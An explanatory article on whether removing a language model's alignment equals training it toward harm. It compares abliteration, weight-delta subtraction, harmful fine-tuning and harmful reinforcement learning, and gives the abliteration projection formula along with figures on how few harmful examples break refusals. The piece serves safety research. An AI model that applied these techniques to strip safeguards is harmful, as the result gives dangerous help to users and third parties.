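# Is undoing a language model's alignment the same as training it toward harm?

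## Two ways to make an aligned model comply with harmful requests

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Companies that release chat models train them to be helpful and to refuse requests for harmful help, such as instructions for breaking into a house. Researchers call this training alignment, and they call a model trained this way an aligned model. Anyone with a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, can easily undo this training by changing the weights until the model answers requests it used to refuse.

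There are two broad ways to make an aligned model comply with harmful requests. One is to remove what alignment training added, and the other is to train the model further to give harmful answers. The two methods may produce different models, even though people tend to describe both as stripping out the safeguards.

The difference between removing refusal and training toward harm already matters to people who build defences. *INSEP* (2026) compares defences against abliteration, a method that deletes refusal from the weights. On a small Llama model, the harm scores of the defended versions differed by up to 0.83 under the worst abliteration attack. After 100 steps of training on harmful answers, every defended version scored within 0.07 of the undefended model. These results suggest that the two attacks change a model in different ways.

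### Weights, activations and fine-tuning

Weights stay fixed once training ends. Activations are the numbers the network computes from the weights and a particular input, so they differ from prompt to prompt. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each token separately.

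These parts pass information through the residual stream, a list of numbers that the model keeps for each token. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe it as a channel that does no processing of its own. Each part of a layer reads from the stream, computes a result, and adds it back. The stream at any point is therefore the sum of the token's starting values and everything earlier layers added. It may have hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

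Because the stream is a vector, we can measure how far it points in any given direction. Many researchers suspect that models represent concepts as directions, such as one for sentiment and another for the language of the text. If so, stopping the layers from writing along a concept's direction could be enough to delete that concept.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a much smaller dataset. It starts from weights θ and ends at θ + Δθ, where the training procedure picks the change Δθ that makes the example answers more probable. Full fine-tuning can alter every weight. A cheaper variant is the low-rank adapter, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*. It freezes each original matrix W₀ and learns a correction made of two thin matrices:

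W = W₀ + BA

For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and an adapter of rank 8, B and A together hold 65,536 numbers, compared with almost 16.8 million in W₀. The low rank restricts the form of the change to W₀, but an adapter can still alter behaviour a great deal. Anyone who has kept B and A can recover W₀ exactly by subtracting their product from the adapted matrix.

### From base model to aligned model

A base model is a language model that has been pretrained on text but has had no alignment training. One example comes from Olmo 3, a family of open models. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), its 7-billion-parameter base model was pretrained on 6 trillion tokens and then trained on another 100 billion in a second phase. The conversational version then went through three more stages. Supervised fine-tuning trained it to imitate example answers. Direct preference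 optimisation trained it on about 260,000 pairs of answers, one better than the other. Finally, in reinforcement learning, the model generated its own answers and training made the high-scoring ones more probable.

Other developers order the training stages differently. Apertus 1.5, one of the families in *Represented but misread* (2026), had reinforcement learning before preference optimisation and a separate alignment stage at the end. Some developers also train for personality. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) describes shaping the assistant's character as a critical part of industry practice and presents the first open version of it.

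The training stages that teach a model to refuse also teach it to follow instructions and to recognise where a user's turn stops and its own begins. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports, for example, that the base version of Qwen3-1.7B produced gibberish in response to prompts in chat format because it had never learned the markers that structure a conversation. A method that reversed all of alignment training would therefore remove these abilities along with the refusals.

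### Removing what alignment added

A reversal method removes or cancels what earlier training added, without teaching harmful answers. The most literal one works by subtraction. Take the aligned model's weights, subtract the base model's weights, and the result is the alignment delta:

δ = θ_aligned − θ_base

*Chat Vector* (2023) computes this quantity and adds it to a base model that has had further pretraining in a new language, in order to give that model both instruction following and alignment. *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026) likewise treats the delta as holding the capabilities gained after pretraining. Reversal runs the sum the other way:

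θ_new = θ_aligned − λδ

With λ = 1, the result is exactly the base model. With λ = 0.5, the weights are halfway between those of the aligned model and the base model, and with λ above 1, they go past the base model to values that no training run produced. The method needs both models' weights but no data, and it can change every weight in the network.

The idea that such subtraction has meaningful effects comes from Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments, after which 57% of its outputs were toxic, and then subtracted the resulting change in weights from the original model. The original model's rate of toxic output fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, with little loss in its ability to predict ordinary text, while a random change of the same size had no effect. Subtracting an alignment delta from the pre-alignment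 model may not make it more harmful in the same way, because the experiment removed a narrow behaviour and an alignment delta contains much more than refusal.

Abliteration is much more selective. It grew out of the work of Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, who studied 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on harmful and on harmless requests, recorded the residual stream, and took the difference between the two averages:

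d = mean activation on harmful requests − mean activation on harmless requests

Dividing d by its length gives r, a vector of length one, which is the refusal direction. Each layer and token position gives its own candidate, and the researchers kept the one that worked best in tests on separate requests. The second formula edits the weights. For every matrix W that writes to the residual stream,

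W′ = (I − rrᵀ)W

where I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and rrᵀ picks out the part of a vector that lies along r. The edited matrix writes what it wrote before, minus that part.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the residual stream had only two dimensions, and that the average activation was (4, 5) on harmful requests and (1, 1) on harmless ones. The difference is d = (3, 4), which has length 5, so r = (0.6, 0.8). Let W be a matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). For the input (1, 2), its output is (4, 5), the same as the harmful average. The component of that output along r is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.4. The edited matrix W′ has rows (0.80, −0.32) and (−0.60, 0.24), and its output for the same input is (0.16, −0.12). The component along r is now 0.6 × 0.16 − 0.8 × 0.12 = 0, as it is for every other input to W′.

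Applying the same projection to the harmless average, (1, 1), also gives (0.16, −0.12). The two averages differed only along r, so removing r makes them identical, and a later layer can no longer distinguish them. This example removes one of only two dimensions, while a real model loses one out of thousands. Individual harmful requests may still differ from harmless ones in the remaining dimensions, so an abliterated model might still detect harm in requests it no longer refuses.

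Arditi and his co-authors tested the direction by erasing it and by adding it. Before the intervention, the 13 models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. With the direction erased, they refused less often and gave unsafe answers. Adding the direction to harmless requests produced refusals. Gemma 7B, asked for the health benefits of yoga, declined on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The second test is stronger evidence, because damage to a model might well stop it refusing but would hardly make it refuse a question about yoga in fluent prose.

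The side effects were small. In the largest model of each of the five families, scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, changed by at most 1.4 percentage points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell in all five models, by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Its questions touch on stereotypes and conspiracy theories, topics similar to those chat models refuse.

The edit was narrow enough that a system prompt, the instructions a developer places before a conversation, still reduced harmful answers. Without its standard system prompt, which tells the model to avoid harmful content, the edited Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of test requests. With the prompt, it did so for 22.6%. Arditi and colleagues suspect that the edit disabled refusal but left instruction following intact, so the model still followed an instruction to be safe.

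Abliteration needs the model's weights and two sets of requests, but no harmful answers or training. Its inventors presented the refusal direction, which they found with rules of thumb, as an existence proof, and later work suggests that refusal may involve several directions, as Kabir and Tiganj (2026) note in *Behind Harmful Compliance*.

A third reversal method applies to models that have been through unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge or behaviour. Developers use unlearning when they think refusals are too weak a safeguard and want to remove the ability itself. Reversing it usually means relearning, a short period of further training that brings the lost material back. Relearning requires some training text and changes whichever weights are left trainable. It counts as reversal only if the text does not contain the harmful answers, because otherwise nobody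 can tell whether the model recovered an old ability or learned a new one.

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) disabled a model's ability to give harmful answers by setting selected weights to zero, then fine-tuned the model on a few harmful examples. Most of the ability came back, which they read as a sign that the knowledge had survived. In some cases, though, the retrained model reproduced the form of a harmful answer with nothing usable in it, which looks more like imitation of the examples than recovery.

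### Training toward harm

Harmful fine-tuning trains an aligned model on harmful requests paired with compliant answers. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that a small number of pairs can be enough to make a model comply. They fine-tuned two aligned models on 10, 50 or 100 pairs and tested them on 330 harmful requests that were not in the training data. The table gives the share of requests whose answers received the highest possible harm rating.

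| Model | Before | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 91.8% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.3% | 50.0% | 80.3% | 80.0% |

For Llama-2, training on ten examples meant five weight updates. Ten examples cannot teach a model to answer hundreds of unrelated harmful requests, so the knowledge behind those answers must already have been in the model. Qi and colleagues concluded that alignment makes relatively surface-level changes. That is a reasonable guess, but the speed of the collapse does not settle it, because a few updates can also undo changes that reach deep into a network.

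The same researchers found that ordinary fine-tuning also weakens refusals. One pass over Alpaca, a common dataset of harmless instructions, raised the share of harmful responses from 5.5% to 31.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama-2. This makes it harder to separate removing alignment from teaching harm. Part of the effect of harmful fine-tuning comes from the way any further training wears away earlier training, and only the rest comes from the harmful content of the examples.

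The method requires example answers and a way to train the model, but not direct access to its weights. GPT-3.5 Turbo was a closed model, and the researchers trained it through the fine-tuning service that OpenAI sold to customers. Depending on the set-up, training may change every weight, as in full fine-tuning, or add a low-rank correction through an adapter.

Harmful reinforcement learning does without the example answers. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *HarmRLVR*, showed in five models that rewards alone are enough to reverse alignment. The model writes several answers to each harmful request, and a second model acts as judge and scores them, with higher scores for worse violations. Each answer then gets a value relative to its group:

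A = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive A more probable and answers with a negative A less probable. If four answers score 1, 1, 1 and 5, the average is 2, so the last answer becomes more probable relative to the other three. If all four score the same, the model learns nothing from them. This method therefore relies on differences among answers the model can already produce, whereas harmful fine-tuning trains the model to imitate text written by someone else. The method requires harmful requests, a judge and the ability to train the model. Like fine-tuning, it can change any weight the trainer hasn't frozen.

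Removing a model's alignment and training it toward harm can lead to similar levels of harmful compliance. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) scores answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how willing and useful they are. Abliteration raised the score of the standard Llama 3 8B Instruct, which was aligned but lacked the paper's extra safety training, from 0.09 to 0.76. Fine-tuning undid the extra training in the models that had it. When harmful conversations made up at least a fifth of the attack data, every model scored between 0.66 and 0.87.

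### Three questions that can have different answers

Whether the methods are equivalent involves several questions, which Kabir and Tiganj designed their experiments to separate. Keeping them separate is useful because scores this close can make the methods look equivalent.

The first question is whether the methods lead to the same behaviour on harmful requests. This is hard to measure because a model can stop refusing without starting to help. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) examined answers from abliterated models that one automatic classifier had not marked as refusals. That classifier labelled 55.8% of these answers harmful, while a second labelled 75.1% harmful. The rest included answers too vague or off-topic to be useful. Two methods can therefore reduce refusals equally but differ in how much harmful help the model gives.

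A method aimed at refusal might also worsen a model's other behaviour, such as its arithmetic, factual accuracy, bias or tone in ordinary conversation, or it might leave these unchanged. It might make the model malicious on topics its training didn't cover. This is called emergent misalignment when broadly malicious behaviour appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples.

The third question concerns the model's internal state. Harm recognition, the model's internal or stated judgement that a request is harmful, is distinct from refusal. One model might comply because its activations no longer mark the request as harmful, while another might comply even though its activations mark the harm as clearly as the aligned model's do. A test that only counts compliant answers cannot distinguish these two models.

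### Where alignment might be stored

What one expects from the comparison depends on what one thinks alignment training did. Three pictures are in circulation.

On the first view, alignment is a shallow block on abilities that it leaves unchanged. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for this view. It compares aligned models with their base models, token by token, on harmful answers, and finds that the two differ mostly in the first few tokens. The aligned Llama-2-7B began 96.1% of its responses to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the same requests, but only 2.1% when it was made to start with "I apologize, but I cannot", without any alignment training. Similarly, if an aligned model's answer already has a harmful opening, the model often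 continues it. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) offers a mathematical account of why gradient training would leave the later tokens close to the base model.

Alignment training may build the gate by strengthening something already present in the base model. *SafeEvo* (2026) extracts refusal circuits from base models before any alignment, and *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) finds that, in six pairs of base and aligned models, training after the base stage makes MLP layers write refusal more strongly. Both results are consistent with this account. If alignment training does nothing else, removal and harmful training should open the same gate, and the resulting models should be hard to tell apart on any of the three questions.

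On the second picture, alignment also reorganises the abilities behind the gate. Orgad and colleagues argue that alignment training concentrates the production of harmful answers in a small set of weights that is easier to separate from the model's other abilities. An abliterated model would then be an aligned model without its gate, and its internals would be quite different from those of a base model. Subtracting the whole delta and deleting the refusal direction would therefore be different operations. Harmful training would act on the reorganised network, and there is no particular reason to expect it to restore the original organisation.

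In the third picture, a base model can write in almost anyone's voice, and alignment training makes one of those voices, the helpful assistant, the default. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three models play up to 275 roles and recorded the activations for each. The main axis of variation ran from fantastical figures such as bards and ghosts to evaluators and consultants, with the default assistant near the latter end. The base version of one model had almost the same structure, so this structure seems to come from pretraining. They conclude that later training moves a model toward the assistant's region but only loosely tethers it there.

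If refusal is a trait of the model's assistant character, harmful training may replace that character, which should also change the model's behavior in areas unrelated to the harmful requests in the training data. The 2023 fine-tuning experiments give some evidence of this. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples that had no harmful content but gave it a new identity as an obedient agent raised its share of harmful responses to as much as 87.3%. Abliteration may well remove refusal without replacing the character. In preliminary tests, Arditi and colleagues saw no change in their edited models' chat personality apart from the missing refusals.

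## What theory predicts about where each route ends

Arithmetic guarantees that subtracting the whole alignment delta δ returns exactly the base model, however deep the changes from alignment training went. This reversal method requires no understanding of those changes, but it removes the model's chat training along with its refusals.

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) observed this loss incidentally in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*. They moved in a straight line from the weights of the base Llama-2-7B to those of its chat version and tested the models along the way on 80 harmful requests. As they expected, the base model refused far less than the chat model. But when they used the chat model's prompt format, the base model sometimes repeated the system prompt, and the refusal detector, which looked for set phrases, counted the repetition as a refusal.

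Subtracting the delta twice from the aligned weights gives θ_base − δ, which is as far from the base weights as the aligned weights are, but in the opposite direction. Pretraining produced base weights that predict text well, and alignment training moved them to a point where they still do, but nothing guarantees that a model with weights θ_base − δ can write a sentence. Harmful fine-tuning can also take a model's behaviour past the base model's, but it is much less likely to end in gibberish because each step makes some piece of fluent text more probable.

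### The same point in the model's outputs

A similar calculation works for the probabilities a model gives to its answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of alignment training, the model receives a reward r for each answer and a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Without this penalty, training can narrow the model to a few high-scoring answers that exploit errors in the reward (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026).

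The best possible solution to this trade-off has an exact form, which Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, use as their starting point. For a prompt x and an answer y,

π_aligned(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π is the probability of the answer, and Z(x) rescales the results so they add up to 1. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to statistical physics and control theory, and notes that language model researchers largely rediscovered it.

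Undoing alignment means setting r to zero. Since exp(0) = 1, the reward drops out and the reference model remains. In practice the reference has usually already been through supervised fine-tuning, so removing the reward would leave a model that can still hold a conversation, and that still refuses if its supervised examples included refusals. Getting back to the base model requires undoing the supervised fine-tuning too. For simplicity, the example below uses the base model as the reference.

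Suppose a model can only comply with a harmful request or refuse it. In this invented example, the base model complies 60% of the time and the aligned model 2%. The natural scale here is log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of complying to the chance of refusing, because a reward adds to or subtracts from it. The base model's log-odds are ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.41 and the aligned model's are ln(0.02/0.98) = −3.89, so alignment lowered the log-odds by 4.30.

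| Alignment removed | Log-odds of complying | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.89 | 2% |
| Half | −1.74 | 15% |
| All | 0.41 | 60% |
| The same step again | 4.70 | 99% |

The base model in this example refuses 40% of harmful requests for reasons that come from pretraining rather than alignment. A full undo returns the model to this base and leaves those refusals in place. The second step goes past the base model and removes them too, because it in effect rewards the opposite of what alignment rewarded. This difference also appears in real models. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *Emulated Disalignment* that reversing the sign of the alignment signal produced behaviour about twice as harmful as the base model's.

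Harmful reinforcement learning fits the same formula. It starts from the aligned model, which now serves as the reference, and rewards harm with some score h under a drift penalty β′:

π_harmful ∝ π_aligned · exp(h/β′) ∝ π_base · exp(r/β + h/β′)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". The result equals the base model only if the two terms in the last exponent cancel for every possible answer, apart from a constant for each prompt. That is very unlikely, because the alignment reward covers tone, accuracy, format and helpfulness as well as refusal, while a judge of harm scores only harm. This kind of training should therefore leave much of the assistant's behavior unchanged, and the strength of the new reward should determine how often the model complies. In the toy example, a harm reward of exactly 4.30 would give 60% compliance, the same rate as the base model, so anyone who measured only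 compliance would wrongly conclude that the model had returned to its base version.

Rewards, unlike example answers, can only raise or lower the probability of answers the model might already write. The formula multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by a factor that depends on its reward, so an answer with zero probability stays at zero however large its reward.

These predictions describe an ideal optimum, which real training only approximates. Removing a reward from the outputs also differs from subtracting weights, because a network's outputs do not change in proportion to its weights. Liu and colleagues tried mixing the weights of the reference and aligned models, which takes less computation than mixing their outputs, but it worked less well.

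Compliance may also change abruptly along the way. Peng and colleagues tested models on the line between Llama-2's base and chat weights and found that safety stayed level for some distance around the chat model. They had each model always choose its most probable next token, which may partly explain the result. If the toy model likewise always gave its more probable answer, it would keep refusing until about 91% of the alignment was gone, then switch to complying.

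### The elasticity account

Ordinary fine-tuning follows whatever data it receives, so neither calculation predicts an endpoint for it. But Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, propose that language models are elastic, meaning that an aligned model tends to revert to its pretrained behaviour when someone trains it further.

"Language Models Resist Alignment" defines inverse alignment as an operation that brings an aligned model back to within a small distance ε of the starting model, on some chosen measure of behaviour, using a much smaller dataset than the one used to align it. Elasticity exists if a simple operation and a small dataset can achieve this. The definition excludes a model that has only stopped refusing, as well as one that has gone well past the base model. Subtracting the full delta meets the definition with a distance of zero and no data.

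The theoretical argument treats a language model as a compression program. A model that gives the next token a probability p can encode that token in −log₂ p bits, so a token with probability 1/8 costs three bits and a token with probability 1/2 costs one. Better prediction therefore means a shorter code. Ji and colleagues assume that the model learns the probabilities of all its training data pooled together, with each dataset counting in proportion to its size:

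p = (|D₁|p₁ + |D₂|p₂ + |D₃|p₃) / (|D₁| + |D₂| + |D₃|)

D₁ is the pretraining text, D₂ the alignment data and D₃ a small amount of new fine-tuning data. Let k = |D₁|/|D₂|, which is very large, and l = |D₃|/|D₂|, which is very small. Let γ₁ and γ₂ measure how badly the model compresses the pretraining and alignment data, so that higher is worse. Their main theorem is

dγ₁/dl > 0, dγ₂/dl > 0, and dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl)

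where Θ means "of the same order as". If the pretraining set is 10,000 times the size of the alignment set, then new data damages the model's fit to the alignment set on the order of 10,000 times as fast. Ji and his co-authors compare this to a stiff spring and a soft spring joined end to end. The same force stretches both, but it stretches the soft one much further.

They support the account with two kinds of experiment. In the first, they fine-tuned three base models on three datasets, saved three checkpoints along the way, and trained each checkpoint on the answers of another. Training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's answers gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, but the difference was sometimes tiny, with losses of 0.1719 and 0.1721 in the closest case. Another possible explanation is that the later checkpoint has already passed through the earlier one's state,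 which may make that state easier to recover without any pull from pretraining.

In the second experiment, the researchers trained Gemma 2B and Llama-2 7B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews or safe conversations, then on 100 to 2,000 negative reviews or unsafe conversations. Models trained on more positive or safe examples started with better scores, but their scores fell faster and ended up worse. The fall then levelled off, which the researchers took as a sign that the models had come close to the pretrained distribution. The initial drop was faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining. The pattern also held for film reviews when the negative examples came first, so it is not specific to safety.

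The worse final scores are hard to reconcile with the spring analogy. If the base model were the resting point, models that started further from it might return faster, but they should all stop in the same place. The second stage also trained the models on the opposite behaviour, so we can't tell from a safety score how much of the change came from undoing the earlier training and how much came from training in the other direction.

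### Does further training lead back to the base model?

Both derivatives in the theorem are positive, so new data also worsens the model's fit to the pretraining text, though far more slowly than its fit to the alignment data. Likewise, both springs stretch in the analogy. The theorem therefore supports the claim that alignment degrades first, but not the stronger claim that the model returns to its pretrained state.

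The pooled formula also leaves out the order of training and most of what the new data contains. Its result depends mainly on the size of D₃, so harmful and harmless datasets of the same size should do similar damage. But in fine-tuning experiments by Qi, Zeng and colleagues, ten harmful examples damaged Llama-2's refusals far more than a full pass over a large set of harmless instructions did.

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) extended elasticity to individual training examples and measured the distance to the base model directly. An example's gradient determines how training on it would change the weights, and the gradient's size indicates how large the change would be. The researchers selected 3,000 of the 15,000 harmless examples in Dolly, an instruction dataset, in three different ways, and fine-tuned aligned models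 on each selection. They measured how often the models gave unsafe answers to harmful requests, and the KL divergence between their outputs and those of the base and aligned models. Before fine-tuning, the unsafe rates were 2.1% for Qwen and 3.2% for Llama.

| Model | Examples chosen | Unsafe answers | Distance to base | Distance to aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Largest gradients | 18.4% | 0.14 | 0.25 |
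| Qwen-2.5-7B | Random | 12.7% | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Middling gradients | 5.8% | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Largest gradients | 15.1% | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Random | 9.8% | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Middling gradients | 4.9% | 0.68 | 0.06 |

In both models, the examples with the largest gradients led to more unsafe answers and to outputs closer to the base model's. This is better evidence for elasticity than a falling safety score would be, but it shows only that the models moved toward their base versions, not that they reached them. The Llama model gave nearly five times as many unsafe answers as before but was still far closer to its aligned version than to its base version.

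Part of the movement back toward the base model may have little to do with safety. When Bach and colleagues audited the examples, those with the largest gradients had answers averaging 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 for those with mid-sized gradients. Many were classification tasks or questions with short factual answers. An aligned model writes at length, so a terse answer conflicts with its style and produces a large gradient. Training on such answers probably weakens the chat style, and a model without its chat style will look more like a base model regardless of how its refusals change. Bach and colleagues also checked whether the weights moved back toward the base model and found only weak correlations. *AsFT* (2025) measured almost no overlap between the weight changes from alignment and those from harmful fine-tuning.

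*SafeCOMM* (2025) reports another apparent sign of return. It compared models fine-tuned on telecommunications data with their unaligned base versions. On harmful prompts, their probabilities differed widely for the first few tokens of an answer, then quickly converged. But Qi, Panda and colleagues had found much the same pattern in aligned models without further fine-tuning. The similarity in later tokens may therefore have existed before the telecommunications fine-tuning, and the tuned models still differed from the base in the opening tokens, where most refusals begin.

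A model can also become unsafe without returning to its base version. Peng and colleagues added random changes to the weights of four aligned models. Small changes left safety intact, but larger ones destroyed it abruptly, and the models still wrote fluently after they stopped refusing. A random direction among billions of weights has almost no chance of pointing at the base model.

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) considers a simpler explanation, catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning overwrites old. In its experiments, a model was trained on questions from the Dolly dataset, once with the dataset's answers and once with the model's own. Safety fell much less with the model's own answers, so the damage seems to come from the new content rather than from fine-tuning itself. Forgetting explains lost refusals about as well as elasticity does, without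 requiring the model to end up in any particular state.

The most direct test of a return comes from Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*. They took base models with a little instruction training, trained them to give safe answers, and then trained them on unsafe ones. They found the point in the second stage where the safety score was closest to its original level. If the model had really returned, it should have given the safe answers from the first stage the same probability as it did before that stage.

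The average log-probability per token of those safe answers stayed above the base model's in all three runs and all four tasks, two of which involved film reviews and one bad advice. In one run with Gemma-2-2B, it was −1.376 for the base model and −1.041 after 1,024 steps of safety training and a full reversal in behaviour. This corresponds to a typical token probability of about 25% for the base model and 35% after the reversal. The gap was larger after longer safety training. The models also relearned the first behaviour faster the longer they had originally trained on it.

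The researchers' mathematics explains how a matching score can hide such a difference. Let S be the probability of an aligned answer, π⁺ the model's probabilities among aligned answers, and π⁻ its probabilities among the rest. For answers one token long, π = Sπ⁺ + (1 − S)π⁻, and a small change in the model splits into

Δπ = ΔS(π⁺ − π⁻) + SΔπ⁺ + (1 − S)Δπ⁻

Only the first term changes the safety score S, while the others change which aligned and harmful answers the model gives. Training can restore S to its old value without restoring the other terms, so two models can both comply with 60% of harmful requests and still give very different answers.

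Huang and colleagues also derive a pull that resembles elasticity but does not depend directly on the amount of pretraining data. In their simplest case it has the form

−S·c⁺ + (1 − S)·c⁻

where c⁺ and c⁻ measure how narrowly the model concentrates its aligned and non-aligned answers on a few options. When S is close to 1, the pull is downward, and when S is close to 0, it is upward. It vanishes at S = c⁻/(c⁺ + c⁻), a balance set by the variety of the model's current answers. With invented values of 0.9 for stock refusals and 0.1 for varied harmful answers, that balance is only 10% aligned.

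This implies that models trained on repetitive refusals should lose them faster, which would not follow from dataset size alone. The researchers trained models on the same harmful prompts with four sets of safe answers, ranging from a single stock sentence to rewrites in ten styles. Models trained on the narrower sets did lose their safety faster, even when the second stage of training contained only ordinary instructions. Pretraining was the same in every case, so the amount of it cannot explain the difference. The evidence is indirect because nobody can yet measure these forces in a full-sized model. The theory also covers only supervised fine-tuning on limited data.

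Models that had learned to give bad advice mostly stopped doing so within a few steps of training on good advice. If the base model is a resting point, as Ji et al. propose, then a model trained past it toward harm should also tend to move back toward it. Ordinary further training should make that model less harmful, but should leave a model that had truly returned to its base version roughly unchanged. This difference would distinguish the two models even if their compliance scores matched.

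## Three routes compared side by side in the same models

Under the theory, two models can have the same compliance score but be in quite different states. Kabir and Tiganj tested this in April 2026 on two aligned models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They abliterated one copy of each, trained a second with harmful fine-tuning and a third with harmful reinforcement learning, and compared all six copies with the originals.

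The comparison did not include base models or models made by subtracting the alignment delta. The results therefore show how far each method moves a model from its aligned state, but not whether any method returns it to the base model.

### Similar scores for harmful compliance

Both kinds of training used the same 64 harmful requests and could change every weight. The researchers switched off the drift penalty for reinforcement learning, so nothing in the reward kept the models close to their aligned versions.

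GPT-4o-mini then used a 1-to-5 scale to rate the models' answers to harmful requests from two other collections. All six models averaged between about 4.6 and 5. The training data included none of these requests, so the trained models had learned something more general than how to answer 64 questions.

The researchers had difficulty matching the fine-tuned model's compliance to that of the reinforcement-trained models. Compliance stayed noticeably lower when they stopped fine-tuning early, but the model deteriorated when they continued. They chose to match compliance and accept the deterioration.

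How closely the three altered models match on harmful requests also depends on the test. On requests pooled from two other benchmarks, the three Qwen models complied with 67% to 74%. The Llama models differed more. The fine-tuned one complied with 46%, compared with 78% after abliteration and 81% after reinforcement learning. One of the benchmarks was built to catch answers that sound harmful but are made up. Counting only answers that were both compliant and valid, the fine-tuned Llama scored 31%, about half the score of either of the other two.

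### General ability

The differences were much larger on ordinary tasks. The table gives scores on GSM8K (school maths problems), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and IFEval (instructions that a program can check, such as a length limit).

| Model | Test | Aligned | Abliterated | Reinforcement-trained | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | GSM8K | 83.8 | 84.7 | 83.7 | 74.6 |
| Qwen | HumanEval | 85.4 | 84.8 | 84.1 | 71.3 |
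| Qwen | IFEval | 68.9 | 69.5 | 66.8 | 24.9 |
| Llama | GSM8K | 76.9 | 77.0 | 77.5 | 2.4 |
| Llama | HumanEval | 68.3 | 66.5 | 68.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama | IFEval | 60.3 | 60.9 | 60.9 | 23.6 |

Abliteration and reinforcement learning cost almost nothing here, while fine-tuning left a Llama model that could not write a single working program.

Kabir and Tiganj report two very different sets of GSM8K scores for Qwen. In one, fine-tuning cut the score from 71.3 to 9.1, and the other methods each cut it to 69.4. The other set, shown in the table, used flexible extraction, which accepts a correct number even if it isn't in the expected format. If that explains the difference, the fine-tuned Qwen could still do most of the arithmetic but no longer formatted its answers as asked, which would fit its low IFEval score. The fine-tuned Llama failed even with flexible extraction.

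Tests of bias and truthfulness give less consistent results. ToxiGen tests whether a model can recognise toxic statements about social groups, and BBQ tests whether it relies on stereotypes when answering questions.

| Model | Test | Aligned | Abliterated | Reinforcement-trained | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | ToxiGen | 83.4 | 68.4 | 82.9 | 58.7 |
| Qwen | BBQ | 77.2 | 79.8 | 75.9 | 44.7 |
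| Qwen | TruthfulQA | 62.9 | 60.2 | 60.0 | 45.9 |
| Llama | ToxiGen | 84.9 | 83.0 | 76.0 | 43.2 |
| Llama | BBQ | 64.1 | 62.1 | 49.1 | 38.0 |
| Llama | TruthfulQA | 55.0 | 50.8 | 45.0 | 41.4 |

Fine-tuning did the most damage in every row, but the order of the other two methods varied. In Qwen, abliteration lowered the ToxiGen score by 15 points, while reinforcement learning barely lowered it. In Llama, reinforcement learning lowered the BBQ score by 15 points and abliteration by only 2. Two models with one training run for each are too few to tell whether this difference reflects the model families or chance.

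A second side-by-side comparison supports the general ranking. Halloran (2026), in *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models*, applied abliteration and a form of harmful fine-tuning to six models, three of them reasoning models. Averaged over seven tests, general ability fell by 2.2% after abliteration and 13.4% after fine-tuning. When the models summarised long discussions, the share of summaries that contradicted the source rose by 41 percentage points after fine-tuning and fell by about 2 after abliteration. But in the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B, general ability fell more after abliteration (5.4%) than after fine-tuning (2.8%).

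Good benchmark scores do not prove that abliteration removes only refusal. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) analyzed 21,600 decisions under uncertainty and found that deleting the refusal direction also shifted choices unrelated to refusal. A knowledge test would miss this shift because it measures what a model knows, not what it tends to choose.

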